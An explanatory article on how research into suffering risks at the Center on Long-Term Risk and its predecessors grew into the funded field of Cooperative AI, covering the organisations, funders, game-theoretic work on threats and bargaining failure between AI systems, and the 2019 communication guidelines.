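# From Suffering-Risk Research to Cooperative AI: How a Concern About AI Conflict Became a Funded Field

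## What are suffering risks and Cooperative AI, and which organisations connect them?

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Cooperative AI is research on artificial intelligence that helps humans, machines and institutions find ways to improve their joint welfare. A small institute concerned with extreme suffering developed the idea of s-risks in the 2010s. Researchers at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo introduced the name Cooperative AI in 2020. The two subjects now share a funder, several people and some technical ideas.

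The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London group that works on suffering risks, had about ten full-time-equivalent staff in December 2020 and a budget of $1.83 million for the following year, according to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. A few people worked on the subject elsewhere, such as Tobias Baumann at the Center for Reducing Suffering. CLR's first priority for 2021 was cooperation and conflict in the context of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did.

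Five months later, on 4 May 2021, a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), with a $15 million commitment, about eight times CLR's annual budget. The money came from a Swiss nonprofit that some of CLR's staff were advising. The prospective trustees CAIF listed included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic that year, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. CAIF's stated mission was to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and did not mention suffering.

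### Suffering risks

In June 2017, Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), CLR's predecessor, introduced newcomers to s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that we should focus on the long-term future because most of the beings we could affect may live then and because we can predictably improve their lives.

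Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, classified risks by how many individuals a bad outcome would affect and how bad it would be for each. A fatal car crash ends its victims' lives but affects few people. Factory farming affects vast numbers of animals, and Daniel took it as a common view that a battery hen's life is worse than no life at all. An s-risk would be roughly as bad as factory farming for each individual but would affect far more of them. The victims might include artificial minds, if such minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

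The exact definition of an s-risk has changed. In Daniel's talk, an s-risk would involve vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. CLR now uses the term "cosmically significant" for the amount of suffering required, meaning significant relative to the suffering one expects in the future. For example, if humanity settled thousands of planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today, that future would easily meet the older definition, but it may not meet the newer one if one already expected a future of that kind.

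Daniel explicitly rejected the inference that the worst risk must be the most urgent. Urgency also depends on how probable the outcome is, whether anyone can prevent it, and how many people are already trying. The group's writings differ in tone on probability. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction. How much this matters depends on one's ethics. People who expect the future to be very good on balance have reason to put extinction first, but those who think happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering have much less reason to, and the Center's staff mostly start from the second view. The case for prioritising s-risks therefore relies on a contested moral weighting, which may be one reason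 so few people worked on them.

CLR usually gives three sources of s-risk, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* lists them as malevolence, accident and conflict:

- Malevolence covers agents who want others to suffer, out of sadism or hatred, for example.
- Accident covers suffering that nobody intends. Daniel imagined a first generation of sentient AI systems that cannot communicate in language, so that their makers hurt them without noticing. A powerful AI might also run simulations containing sentient beings just to learn something useful for an unrelated goal.
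- Conflict covers suffering that arises when agents compete, threaten or punish one another, even if every one of them would prefer less suffering.

Daniel illustrated conflict with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. An operator wants the digital copy of a woman's mind to run the woman's smart home. When the copy refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she experiences months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. He does this to make her comply, not because he enjoys it. The episode shows how conflict can cause suffering, though one victim is far too few for an s-risk. By the end of 2019 the group had made conflict between advanced AI systems its main subject, because it thought threats might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

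CLR's beginner's guide also uses a classification that Baumann proposed in 2018. It distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing some large goal; agential s-risks, in which an agent causes the suffering deliberately; and natural s-risks, in which suffering happens without any agent's intervention, as among wild animals. Categories from the two schemes can overlap. When an AI system carries out a threat, for example, the suffering comes from conflict and is also agential, because the system inflicts it on purpose.

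### Cooperation problems

The standard example of a cooperation problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, Ann and Bob each face one year in prison and cannot talk to each other. Either may betray the other, which takes one year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two years to the other person's.

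| | Bob stays silent | Bob betrays Ann |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays silent** | Ann 1 year, Bob 1 year | Ann 3 years, Bob 0 |
| **Ann betrays Bob** | Ann 0, Bob 3 years | Ann 2 years, Bob 2 years |

If Bob stays silent, Ann cuts her sentence from one year to none by betraying him. If Bob betrays her, she cuts it from three years to two by betraying him too. She does better by betraying him whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both betray, and both serve two years when they could have served one. The dilemma arises with any numbers, as long as each player ranks the four payoffs in the order given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, from best to worst: the temptation to betray alone, the reward for joint cooperation, the punishment for joint betrayal, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

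Ann and Bob each already know the whole table, so a commitment, meaning a way of binding oneself in advance, would help them where better information would not. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) use the dilemma to make this point in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Suppose Ann can bind herself, in a way that Bob can verify, to stay silent if and only if he does. Bob now gets one year in prison if he stays silent and two if he betrays Ann, because she will betray him as well. Both therefore stay silent.

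The same device can do harm. If Ann can bind herself to a promise, she can also bind herself to hurt Bob unless he pays her. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns on its website that an ability to commit to beneficial agreements could also serve coercive threats. People who worried about AI systems carrying out threats and people who wanted AI systems to keep agreements therefore both had to understand how machines might make credible commitments.

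Dafoe and colleagues define problems of cooperation as those in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They define Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, whether humans or machines, find such improvements. This broad definition covers self-driving cars merging in traffic and governments preparing for a pandemic, neither of which has much to do with s-risks. It also covers bargaining failure, in which the parties fight or forgo a deal although some agreement would have left all of them better off. CLR used that term for the kind of conflict between AI systems that it hoped to prevent.

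### Three chains of organisations

The names need some care, because two of the three organisations or groups of organisations involved have changed theirs.

The research group came first, starting in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) to study future suffering. That month Brian Tomasik, who had published essays on reducing suffering since 2006, ran a Facebook poll to choose its name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. FRI's parent was the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which originally coordinated the effective altruism movement in German-speaking countries and handed that work to others in 2018. In March 2020, FRI and EAF's work on s-risks came together under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The staff stopped using the EAF brand, though their legal entities kept the name (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).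 CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to its *About us* page.

The funder started in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) and has changed its name twice. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. By March 2025 it had become Macroscopic Ventures, the name used that month in the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. CAIF's website now credits its $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, while pages from 2021 credit CERR, but both refer to the same commitment.

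The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts the funder's 2025 grants at around $30 million. It lists the funder's main aims as reducing risks from conflict, reducing misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. These aims correspond fairly closely to conflict, malevolence and accident, if the unnoticed suffering of artificial minds counts as accident.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) have kept their names. FOCAL, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. According to CAIF's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 to FOCAL, which received another $3 million from CERR. By 2026 CAIF had larger partners. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited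 research on the risks of many AI agents interacting at once (ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency).

People and money connect the chains. Jesse Clifton, who became CLR's research director around the time of the renaming, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of CAIF. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a paper on cooperation between AI agents, acknowledges support from all three chains. Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, who had once worked at FRI, thank CAIF and Polaris Ventures for funding, and the paper's team thanks CLR for computing power.

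| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | FRI starts | Timelines Wiki |
| September 2016 | David Althaus and Lukas Gloor publish *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* | Timelines Wiki |
| June 2017 | Max Daniel presents s-risks in Boston | Timelines Wiki |
| February 2018 | Tobias Baumann publishes an essay on surrogate goals, harmless goals meant to draw threats away from what matters | Timelines Wiki |
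| 2019 | CERR starts in Switzerland | EA Forum |
| August 2019 | Dafoe and colleagues write the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* | Dafoe and colleagues |
| Late 2019 | The s-risk group moves to London and publishes Clifton's agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| March 2020 | FRI becomes CLR | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| December 2020 | *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* appears, for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS | Dafoe and colleagues |
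| May 2021 | A commentary in *Nature* announces CAIF | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| September 2021 | CERR commits $3 million to Carnegie Mellon for FOCAL | EA Forum |
| End of 2021 | CLR becomes an independent charity | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| July 2022 | CERR becomes Polaris Ventures | EA Forum |
| By March 2025 | Polaris Ventures becomes Macroscopic Ventures | EA Forum |
| 2026 | CAIF and its partners open a fund of up to $10 million | Cooperative AI Foundation |

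### Relabelling, or a meeting of two lines

One explanation of this history is relabelling. On this account, people who worried about s-risks found that talk of cosmic suffering put outsiders off, so they presented their work on conflict as research on cooperation and gained legitimacy and funding they could not have got under the old label. Some of the facts fit. When FRI became CLR, its staff deliberately kept the word "suffering" out of the name, partly with academics in mind. The same staff were advising CERR in the months before it committed $15 million to CAIF.

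The rival explanation is that two independent lines of work met. Researchers studying how groups of AI agents learn had their own reasons to study cooperation, and a funder with roots in s-risk research saw that it could support their work. This explanation has some support, since the first draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* came before Clifton's agenda and none of its eight authors listed FRI or CLR as an affiliation. But in May 2019, three months before that draft, the s-risk group held a workshop near San Francisco on preventing "disvalue" from AI. Its 21 participants included researchers from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where most of the paper's authors worked. The institutions were therefore in contact, but this doesn't establish that any of the paper's authors attended the workshop or took ideas from it.

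The relabelling account also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that Cooperative AI began as s-risk research under another name, and the second is that universities, companies and donors were won over by that name. Cooperative AI could have begun independently and still owe much of its growth to people whose first concern was suffering. Or the name could have mattered little, because AI companies would have become interested in interacting agents anyway once they started building them.

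## Why did a group concerned with suffering study conflict between AI systems?

The group was interested in cooperation seven years before the name Cooperative AI appeared. Brian Tomasik wrote an essay on compromise in July 2013, the month FRI started, and he already thought that people who want to reduce suffering should count work on compromise among their most important projects. But he wrote mainly about factions with different values competing to control AI, and the group did not make conflict between AI systems its main subject until 2019.

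### From compromise to conflict

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner could impose its values on the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning. If each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value from racing is 50. Suppose the welfarists instead offer to remove 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. If both sides value this outcome at 60, both do better than by racing.

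The gain comes from each side satisfying its most important wishes first and conceding the rest. Tomasik noted that some agents, which he thought were rare, would have no reason to accept such a deal. For example, an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in reach to a guaranteed half, because half the matter would give it only a quarter of the value.

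What each side gets from such a deal also depends on its power. In a second version of the example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race and the welfarists 20%. A standard bargaining rule then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so both still gain, but the weaker side gets much less. Tomasik accepted this as unavoidable. The result was still attractive for a small group with unusual values, which would probably lose a winner-take-all contest.

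Tomasik also saw that his trades required a way to make deals and keep them. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts, but he compared AI development to the "wild west", where no opponent would be left to hold a faction to its promises once it had won control. He called for urgent research on this problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* lists other early essays of his, on AI arms races and on reasons to be nice to people with other values.

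In 2016 the group was mostly asking which AI outcomes would contain the most suffering, and conflict was a small part of its answer. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the general case for preventing the worst outcomes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets are utopias, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. They argued that people who care much more about suffering than about happiness should try to remove the worst tickets. They thought this might be easier than creating a utopia, which they compared to hitting a bullseye.

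They expected some readers to dismiss their scenarios as speculative, and replied that many unlikely scenarios can add up. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is almost 10%. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the individual probabilities, which they did not estimate. They discussed threats in only one sentence, writing that if one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the side without compassion could extort concessions by threatening to cause something terrible.

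*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) sorted the bad outcomes into three types. In the first, people control the AI but give it bad goals, such as punishing sinners. In the second, the near miss, the makers try to give an AI good values but make a mistake, so it fills space with creatures whose lives it wrongly takes to be good. In the third, nobody controls the AI and it causes suffering as a side effect. Gloor wanted "fail-safe" measures that would make failures less terrible, such as a modest backup goal that takes over when the main goal fails a safety check. The paper's original subtitle suggested these measures "might be our top intervention".

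Gloor listed war between AI systems as only one of several side effects. He expected it to happen in space, when AIs that had colonised different regions met, because he assumed that an uncontrolled AI would already have taken over Earth and would have no rival there. A year later, Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. The journal *Informatica* published the paper, so the group could publish in a journal even with suffering in the title.

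Conflict had become more prominent by the end of 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation, FRI's parent, planned to study in 2019 how decision theory and AI governance could contribute to "more cooperative AI outcomes". When a reader asked how its research differed from that of other groups concerned with the long-term future, the foundation cited its philosophical focus, which in practice meant a focus on conflict involving AI systems. It also listed its failure to publish a research agenda among its mistakes of 2018.

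In 2019 the group held three workshops, in Berlin, near San Francisco and near London, that helped it develop the agenda. It also gave a part-time job to the main author, Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics. The agenda has two dates because the group published it in instalments on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, in December 2019, and as one document on its own website in January 2020.

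In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation listed topics it considered very important but had left out of the agenda because they did not fit, including malevolence, rights for sentient digital minds and the near misses that Gloor had written about. The staff chose conflict because they thought s-risks from conflict were among the most important and neglected, and among the easiest to do something about.

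### The argument from conflict to s-risks

The group's writings do not set out the argument as a list of premises, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI systems with different goals, or people using such systems, will bargain with one another.
2. Some of them will make threats, and a threat works by targeting something the other side values.
3. If the other side wants to prevent suffering, carrying out a threat against it could mean creating suffering on a vast scale.
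4. Research can make AI systems better at avoiding conflict, so that fewer threats of this kind are carried out.

Step 1 requires more than one powerful actor, and the group's authors differed on this. Gloor's scenarios mostly began with one AI that had overtaken all its competitors. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treated the number of powerful actors as an open question. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are most peaceful, and Clifton doubted that the question would be simpler for AI, even though a single dominant actor might seem safer because it has nobody left to fight. If one system does take over early, the argument loses most of its force, at least on Earth. The argument does not require superintelligent agents, however, because people with narrow but powerful AI tools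 could also enter a destructive conflict.

Steps 2 and 3 are why the group worried about threats more than about ordinary fighting. An AI can threaten almost any rival with the destruction of its computers, but a threat to create millions of suffering minds works only against a rival that cares about them. This is a problem for AI safety, because giving an AI humane values also gives its opponents something terrible to threaten. Clifton therefore distinguished threats against an AI delegate's own objectives, such as its resources, from threats against the deepest values of the human it serves. Clifton hoped to find ways of steering threats towards the first kind, because the second might be much worse.

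Standard game theory implies that rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats. A simple game in Clifton's agenda, between a Threatener and a Target, illustrates this. If the Target gives in to a threat, it loses 5 and the Threatener gains 5. If it refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat, the Target loses 10 and the Threatener loses 2. Once the Target has refused, carrying out the threat only leaves the Threatener worse off. A Target who sees this will refuse, and a Threatener who expects refusal has no reason to make the threat.

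Clifton gave three reasons why this might not hold for AI:

- An agent that expects to make more threats later may carry one out to build a reputation.
- People often punish unfairness at their own expense. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People regularly reject unfair offers, and AI systems that learn from humans, or evolve in competition with other agents, may do the same.
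- An agent may bind itself in advance, so that by the time the Target refuses it can no longer back down.

Making binding commitments matters most for AI, because a program might be able to show others what it will do in a way that a person cannot.

Even so, both sides would usually do better to settle. Tomasik and Clifton both relied here on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states go to war when war harms both sides. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would do damage worth 20 to each. Fighting gives them an expected 40 and 20. If they instead divide the territory 60 to 40, they get 60 and 40.

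Fearon offered three explanations for why the countries might fight anyway: they cannot trust each other to keep the agreement, they have private information about their strength and reasons to lie about it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton set the last explanation aside, following another political scientist, Robert Powell. If the countries trust a computer simulation of the war, they can run it once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. The first country then has a 60% chance of getting everything, as it would in a real war, but neither country suffers the losses of fighting. Clifton's agenda concentrates on the other two problems, commitment and private information. Highly capable AI systems might solve both on their own, in which case research done today would add little.

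Another reason to doubt step 4, which Clifton raised in the agenda itself, is that research on credible commitment could make threats more effective and more common. Clifton also cited the view that Cold War strategists did harm by naively applying idealised models of rationality. The agenda treats these dangers as a subject for further research and does not estimate whether the benefits would outweigh them.

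Finally, someone could accept all four steps and still work on something else. An AI that is indifferent to people could kill everyone without threatening anyone. That outcome may be more likely than conflict between AIs, and easier to prevent by technical means. Whether conflict should still take priority depends on the same contested moral weighting as the case for s-risks in general.

### What the agenda proposed to study

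The agenda's six groups of research questions fall into four clusters. The first, strategy and governance, covers how many actors will have transformative AI, whether it will favour attack or defence, and what governments and companies could do to make conflict less likely.

One worry in this cluster is that AI systems might race to commit themselves to threats before their rivals do. Clifton illustrated this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither does, they crash and each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each has reason to do it first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

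More transparency could help or harm. A country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. But in a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel only makes sense if the other driver can see it, so transparency also makes dangerous commitments more attractive.

In the second cluster, on credibility and bargaining, Clifton asked how machines could make believable promises and which bargaining methods would avoid destructive conflict. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had shown that players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they submit programs that read each other's code. If each program cooperates with an identical program and betrays any other, both cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. But in practice, a robot may press the button for betrayal even though its program outputs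 "cooperate". This cluster also includes Baumann's surrogate goals for deflecting threats.

Research in the third cluster, current AI architectures, would test such ideas on existing machine-learning systems. Clifton sketched a method for two agents that learn from rewards. Their owners first agree on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both agents' rewards, and each agent then acts to maximise it. Each also watches for signs that the other has stopped cooperating, and punishes it if they appear.

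The punishment is the difficult part. An agent could respond to a single betrayal by doing as much damage to the other as it can from then on. In theory, this deters betrayal if each agent can see exactly what the other does. But if one agent mistakes an accident for a betrayal, the punishment causes the kind of conflict it was meant to prevent. Clifton considered this strategy extremely dangerous and suggested training agents to be more forgiving. The research also includes questions about people who supervise or use AI systems, such as when they believe a machine's commitments.

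Decision theory, the last cluster, is about how an agent should choose when its choice is linked to the choices of similar agents. Clifton used an example that goes back to Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and may not communicate. Each can answer C, to give each of the others $2, or D, to receive $5. Each person receives $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D.

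Whatever the others do, a participant gets $5 more by answering D. But the participants also learn from the letter that they were all chosen for their skill at reasoning about strange situations. If that means they tend to decide alike, choosing C is evidence that the others will choose C too. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes and recommends D, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action indicates and may recommend C. Two copies of the same AI would be in a similar position, and whether they cooperated could depend on which theory their training had in effect given them. Clifton conceded that such formal work may be of little use for machine-learning systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

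### How two reasonable systems can clash

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of some resource. A considers 70 its fair share, perhaps because its owner contributed more, while B believes in equal shares and wants 50. Each can either commit to its demand or yield and take only what the other's demand would leave. The demands add up to 120, so if both commit, they fight and each ends up with 20.

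| | B commits to 50 | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits to 70** | A 20, B 20 | A 70, B 30 |
| **A yields** | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 30 |

If A commits and B yields, neither can do better by changing its choice alone, because A would fall from 70 to 50 and B from 30 to 20. The same is true if A yields and B commits. Each of these combinations is called a Nash equilibrium. One favors A and the other favors B, and the rules of the game don't determine which one the systems should expect. This problem, called equilibrium selection, can arise even if both systems want to avoid a fight, because each may play its part in a different equilibrium. Tomasik had come across the same problem in 2013, when he noted that every division in his table of possible compromises was an equilibrium.

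What each system does will depend on what it expects of the other. Suppose each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will yield:

- A expects 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 from committing, against a safe 50 from yielding.
- B expects 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 from committing, against a safe 30 from yielding.

So both commit, both get 20, and the fight destroys 60 of the 100 units. Neither has miscalculated. A should commit whenever it thinks B is more than 60% likely to yield, and for B the threshold is only one in three. Talking before they commit may not help if they keep these beliefs. A expects 60 from committing and B expects 44, which adds up to 104, so no division of 100 units can give both what they expect.

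The problem here is the agents' beliefs. If B thought there was only a 20% chance that A would yield, it would expect 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 from committing, so it would take the safe 30. A would get 70, which B might find unfair, but they wouldn't fight. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to something before it sees the relevant evidence, and prior selection is the problem of getting agents to start from compatible priors.

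The same problem can lead to a threat being carried out. In Clifton's threat game, the Target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should give in only if it thinks the chance that the Threatener has really committed to carrying out the threat is above 50%. Suppose the Target puts that chance at 40%, but the Threatener assumes the Target puts it at 60%. The Threatener commits, expecting the Target to give in, but the Target refuses and the threat is carried out, which is the worst outcome for both. If the Threatener had known the Target's estimate, it would have had no reason to make the threat.

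Tomasik had been fairly hopeful that very rational agents would come to agree about facts. He expected them to recognise that their different starting beliefs were partly accidents of their history and to move towards common ones, so he thought conflicts of values would be more fundamental in the long run than disagreements about facts. Clifton was less hopeful, because each side may have private information about what it would lose in a conflict, and trying to agree on the right probabilities could itself become a bargaining problem.

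Clifton later explained in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that more evidence may not settle the matter. Two models of an opponent can fit its past behaviour equally well and still lead to different predictions about whether it is bluffing now. An opponent that has never had to carry out a threat gives little evidence of whether it would.

Clifton's agenda suggests making commitments more carefully to remedy this, so that a system commits to fighting only if the other refuses a reasonable division chosen by a rule that both accept. The division has to give each system more than it would expect from the original game. Clifton proposed estimating that expected amount from the equilibrium in which both systems choose at random, with probabilities that leave neither a reason to change. In the example, this gives A 50 and B 30, the same as their safe amounts.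 A rule by the mathematician John Nash picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over these amounts, giving A 60 and B 40.

But the answer depends on the starting point. If B measures gains from the 20 units that each would get in a fight, the same rule gives 50 each. A would then commit to 60 and B to 50, and they would fight again even though both had used Nash's rule. Clifton called the mechanism "brittle" because it fails if the systems use different rules or slightly different estimates, and suggested longer procedures in which the two sides exchange offers.

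A developer who tested A alone would find nothing wrong with it, since A would do well against any system that would accept 30 units. The danger arises when A meets B. Their developers would have to coordinate before deployment on what the systems treat as fair and how they form beliefs about each other to remove it.

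## Why did the group change how it spoke about suffering risks?

By the time the group published Clifton's agenda in December 2019, it had become more careful about how it discussed suffering in public. Its staff wanted other longtermists to work with and fund them. They also feared that writing about terrible futures might move someone to violence, and they found that academics misunderstood the word "suffering".

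The change began before any large funder asked for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk recalled in its plans for 2020 that, until 2018, people worried about s-risks rarely worked with people worried about extinction, although both were concerned about AI. The center thought this was why its work got less attention than it could have. Over about four years, its staff visited other research groups and asked them for feedback. In response, they did less public advocacy for their moral views and more research on how to reduce s-risks. They considered the research more pressing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a concession.

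### The Open Philanthropy grant

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the group's parent, received a two-year grant of $1 million on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, dates the grant to July 2019. One year's share of it was equal to about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

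Open Philanthropy said publicly that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and could be counterproductive without it. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work, though it liked some projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems".

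Preventing war between AI systems is a good example of a shared objective. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering wants to prevent such a war, and so does someone who expects a wonderful future and does not want to lose it. But the group had already planned such research at the end of 2018, before the grant, so Open Philanthropy gave it another reason to emphasise that work but can't have given it the idea. Open Philanthropy did not mention AI when it explained the grant, which it counted as support for the effective altruism community.

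### Two sets of guidelines

EAF first wrote its communication guidelines in March 2019, four months before the award. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) was written for people who want to reduce suffering in the long-term future. It was meant to apply to everything they said publicly, from personal blogs to scholarly publications.

They were worried about people who hold three beliefs at once:

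- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do what seems best by one's own values, even if it breaks common-sense rules and most other people object.
- One should take one's ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction. EAF already argued against the second, and it regarded the third as a core idea of effective altruism that it did not want to discourage. The authors therefore proposed to promote the first belief less. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and lead to more suffering. Even if people only suspected that their community might attempt it, they could lose donors, recruits and access to work on AI alignment.

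Vollmer and colleagues made four requests:

- Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, preferably without mentioning that the future could be bad overall, and reconsider publishing anything that presents destroying the world as praiseworthy.
- Go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against suffering-focused views, and mention, where appropriate, that many effective altruists accept those arguments.
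- Promote cooperation and compromise.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are essential, and put them in context.

A checklist for writers included imagining their least sophisticated reader and asking whether that person might come away wanting to increase the risk of extinction. The authors wanted writers to choose honesty over cooperation where the two conflicted.

They used "cooperation" to mean cooperation between people with different moral views. Their reading list included Tomasik's 2013 essay on compromise, as well as essays on moral trade and on acting with integrity. They did not propose a research field about cooperation between machines, and the guidelines do not use the name "Cooperative AI". The group already found the word useful for diplomatic reasons, but this is not evidence that anyone planned to rename s-risk research.

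Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and was one of the two people who investigated the grant, wrote the second set of guidelines in response to EAF's. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) is for effective altruist organisations that write about the long-term future. Open Philanthropy endorsed it, as did the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, among others.

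Beckstead asked these writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. He listed conflict involving highly general AI systems among the possible causes. He also asked them to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. His reading list included Daniel's 2017 talk on s-risks, whose *Black Mirror* story is the kind of vivid description that EAF now wanted people to handle with care.

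One of Beckstead's requests, in bold because it mattered especially to EAF, was that writers discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms where appropriate. He recommended this only for writers who were comfortable with it, whose audience was open to unusual ideas, and who followed EAF's guidelines. The last condition meant that longtermists who took up EAF's main concern were also supposed to accept its restrictions.

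EAF thought the guidelines benefited it overall. Its co-director Stefan Torges wrote in July 2019 that the group would do less to promote pessimism about the future and s-risks, but that more widely read authors would take its perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important texts by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's research retreat in May. The retreat was probably the workshop near San Francisco. If so, the diplomacy behind the guidelines also helped the group meet researchers from DeepMind and Oxford.

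Torges's message is public because its recipient, Simon Knutsson, published it (Knutsson 2019). Knutsson had been a researcher at FRI and was by then a doctoral student in philosophy in Stockholm. Neither set of guidelines was public at first. Beckstead had not intended to publish his, and EAF wanted people to ask Torges before sharing its guidelines. EAF later published both and listed the delay and its failure to seek feedback more systematically among its mistakes of 2019.

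### Whether the exchange was fair

In a forum discussion of EAF's plans for 2020, one reader objected that the exchange asked more of people with suffering-focused views. If a future contained a million happy lives and a thousand terrible ones, a longtermist who thought it was good overall could mention the terrible lives without giving up anything, because they are bad on that view too. Someone who thought the terrible lives outweighed all the happiness would have to defend the conclusion that this future was bad overall. EAF's guidelines discouraged people from drawing attention to that conclusion and encouraged them to cite arguments against the moral view behind it.

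The reader thought the exchange could still be a big win for people who mainly wanted others to work on s-risks, but that it would be a loss for anyone who thought it important to spread suffering-focused ethics. The reader suggested that perhaps there should be two organisations, one for each purpose.

Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-director, replied that the two sets of guidelines were fairly similar. Both recommended mentioning moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter most to the other side, and both let people represent their own views honestly. He also thought balanced writing would persuade more people in effective altruism. EAF's recent workshops and drafts had drawn much more engagement than its earlier writing on suffering-focused ethics, and most of the people EAF asked for feedback supported the guidelines. He promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. The reader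 accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns.

The texts mostly support the reader's objection, though it overlooked that Beckstead asked longtermists to flag disputed moral assumptions. But he asked them only to familiarise themselves with suffering-focused writing, while Vollmer and colleagues named works that their readers could cite for the opposing view, including Beckstead's own dissertation. Only EAF suggested that some texts might be better left unpublished. This doesn't make the exchange bad for EAF, which wanted attention for s-risks more than converts to its ethics.

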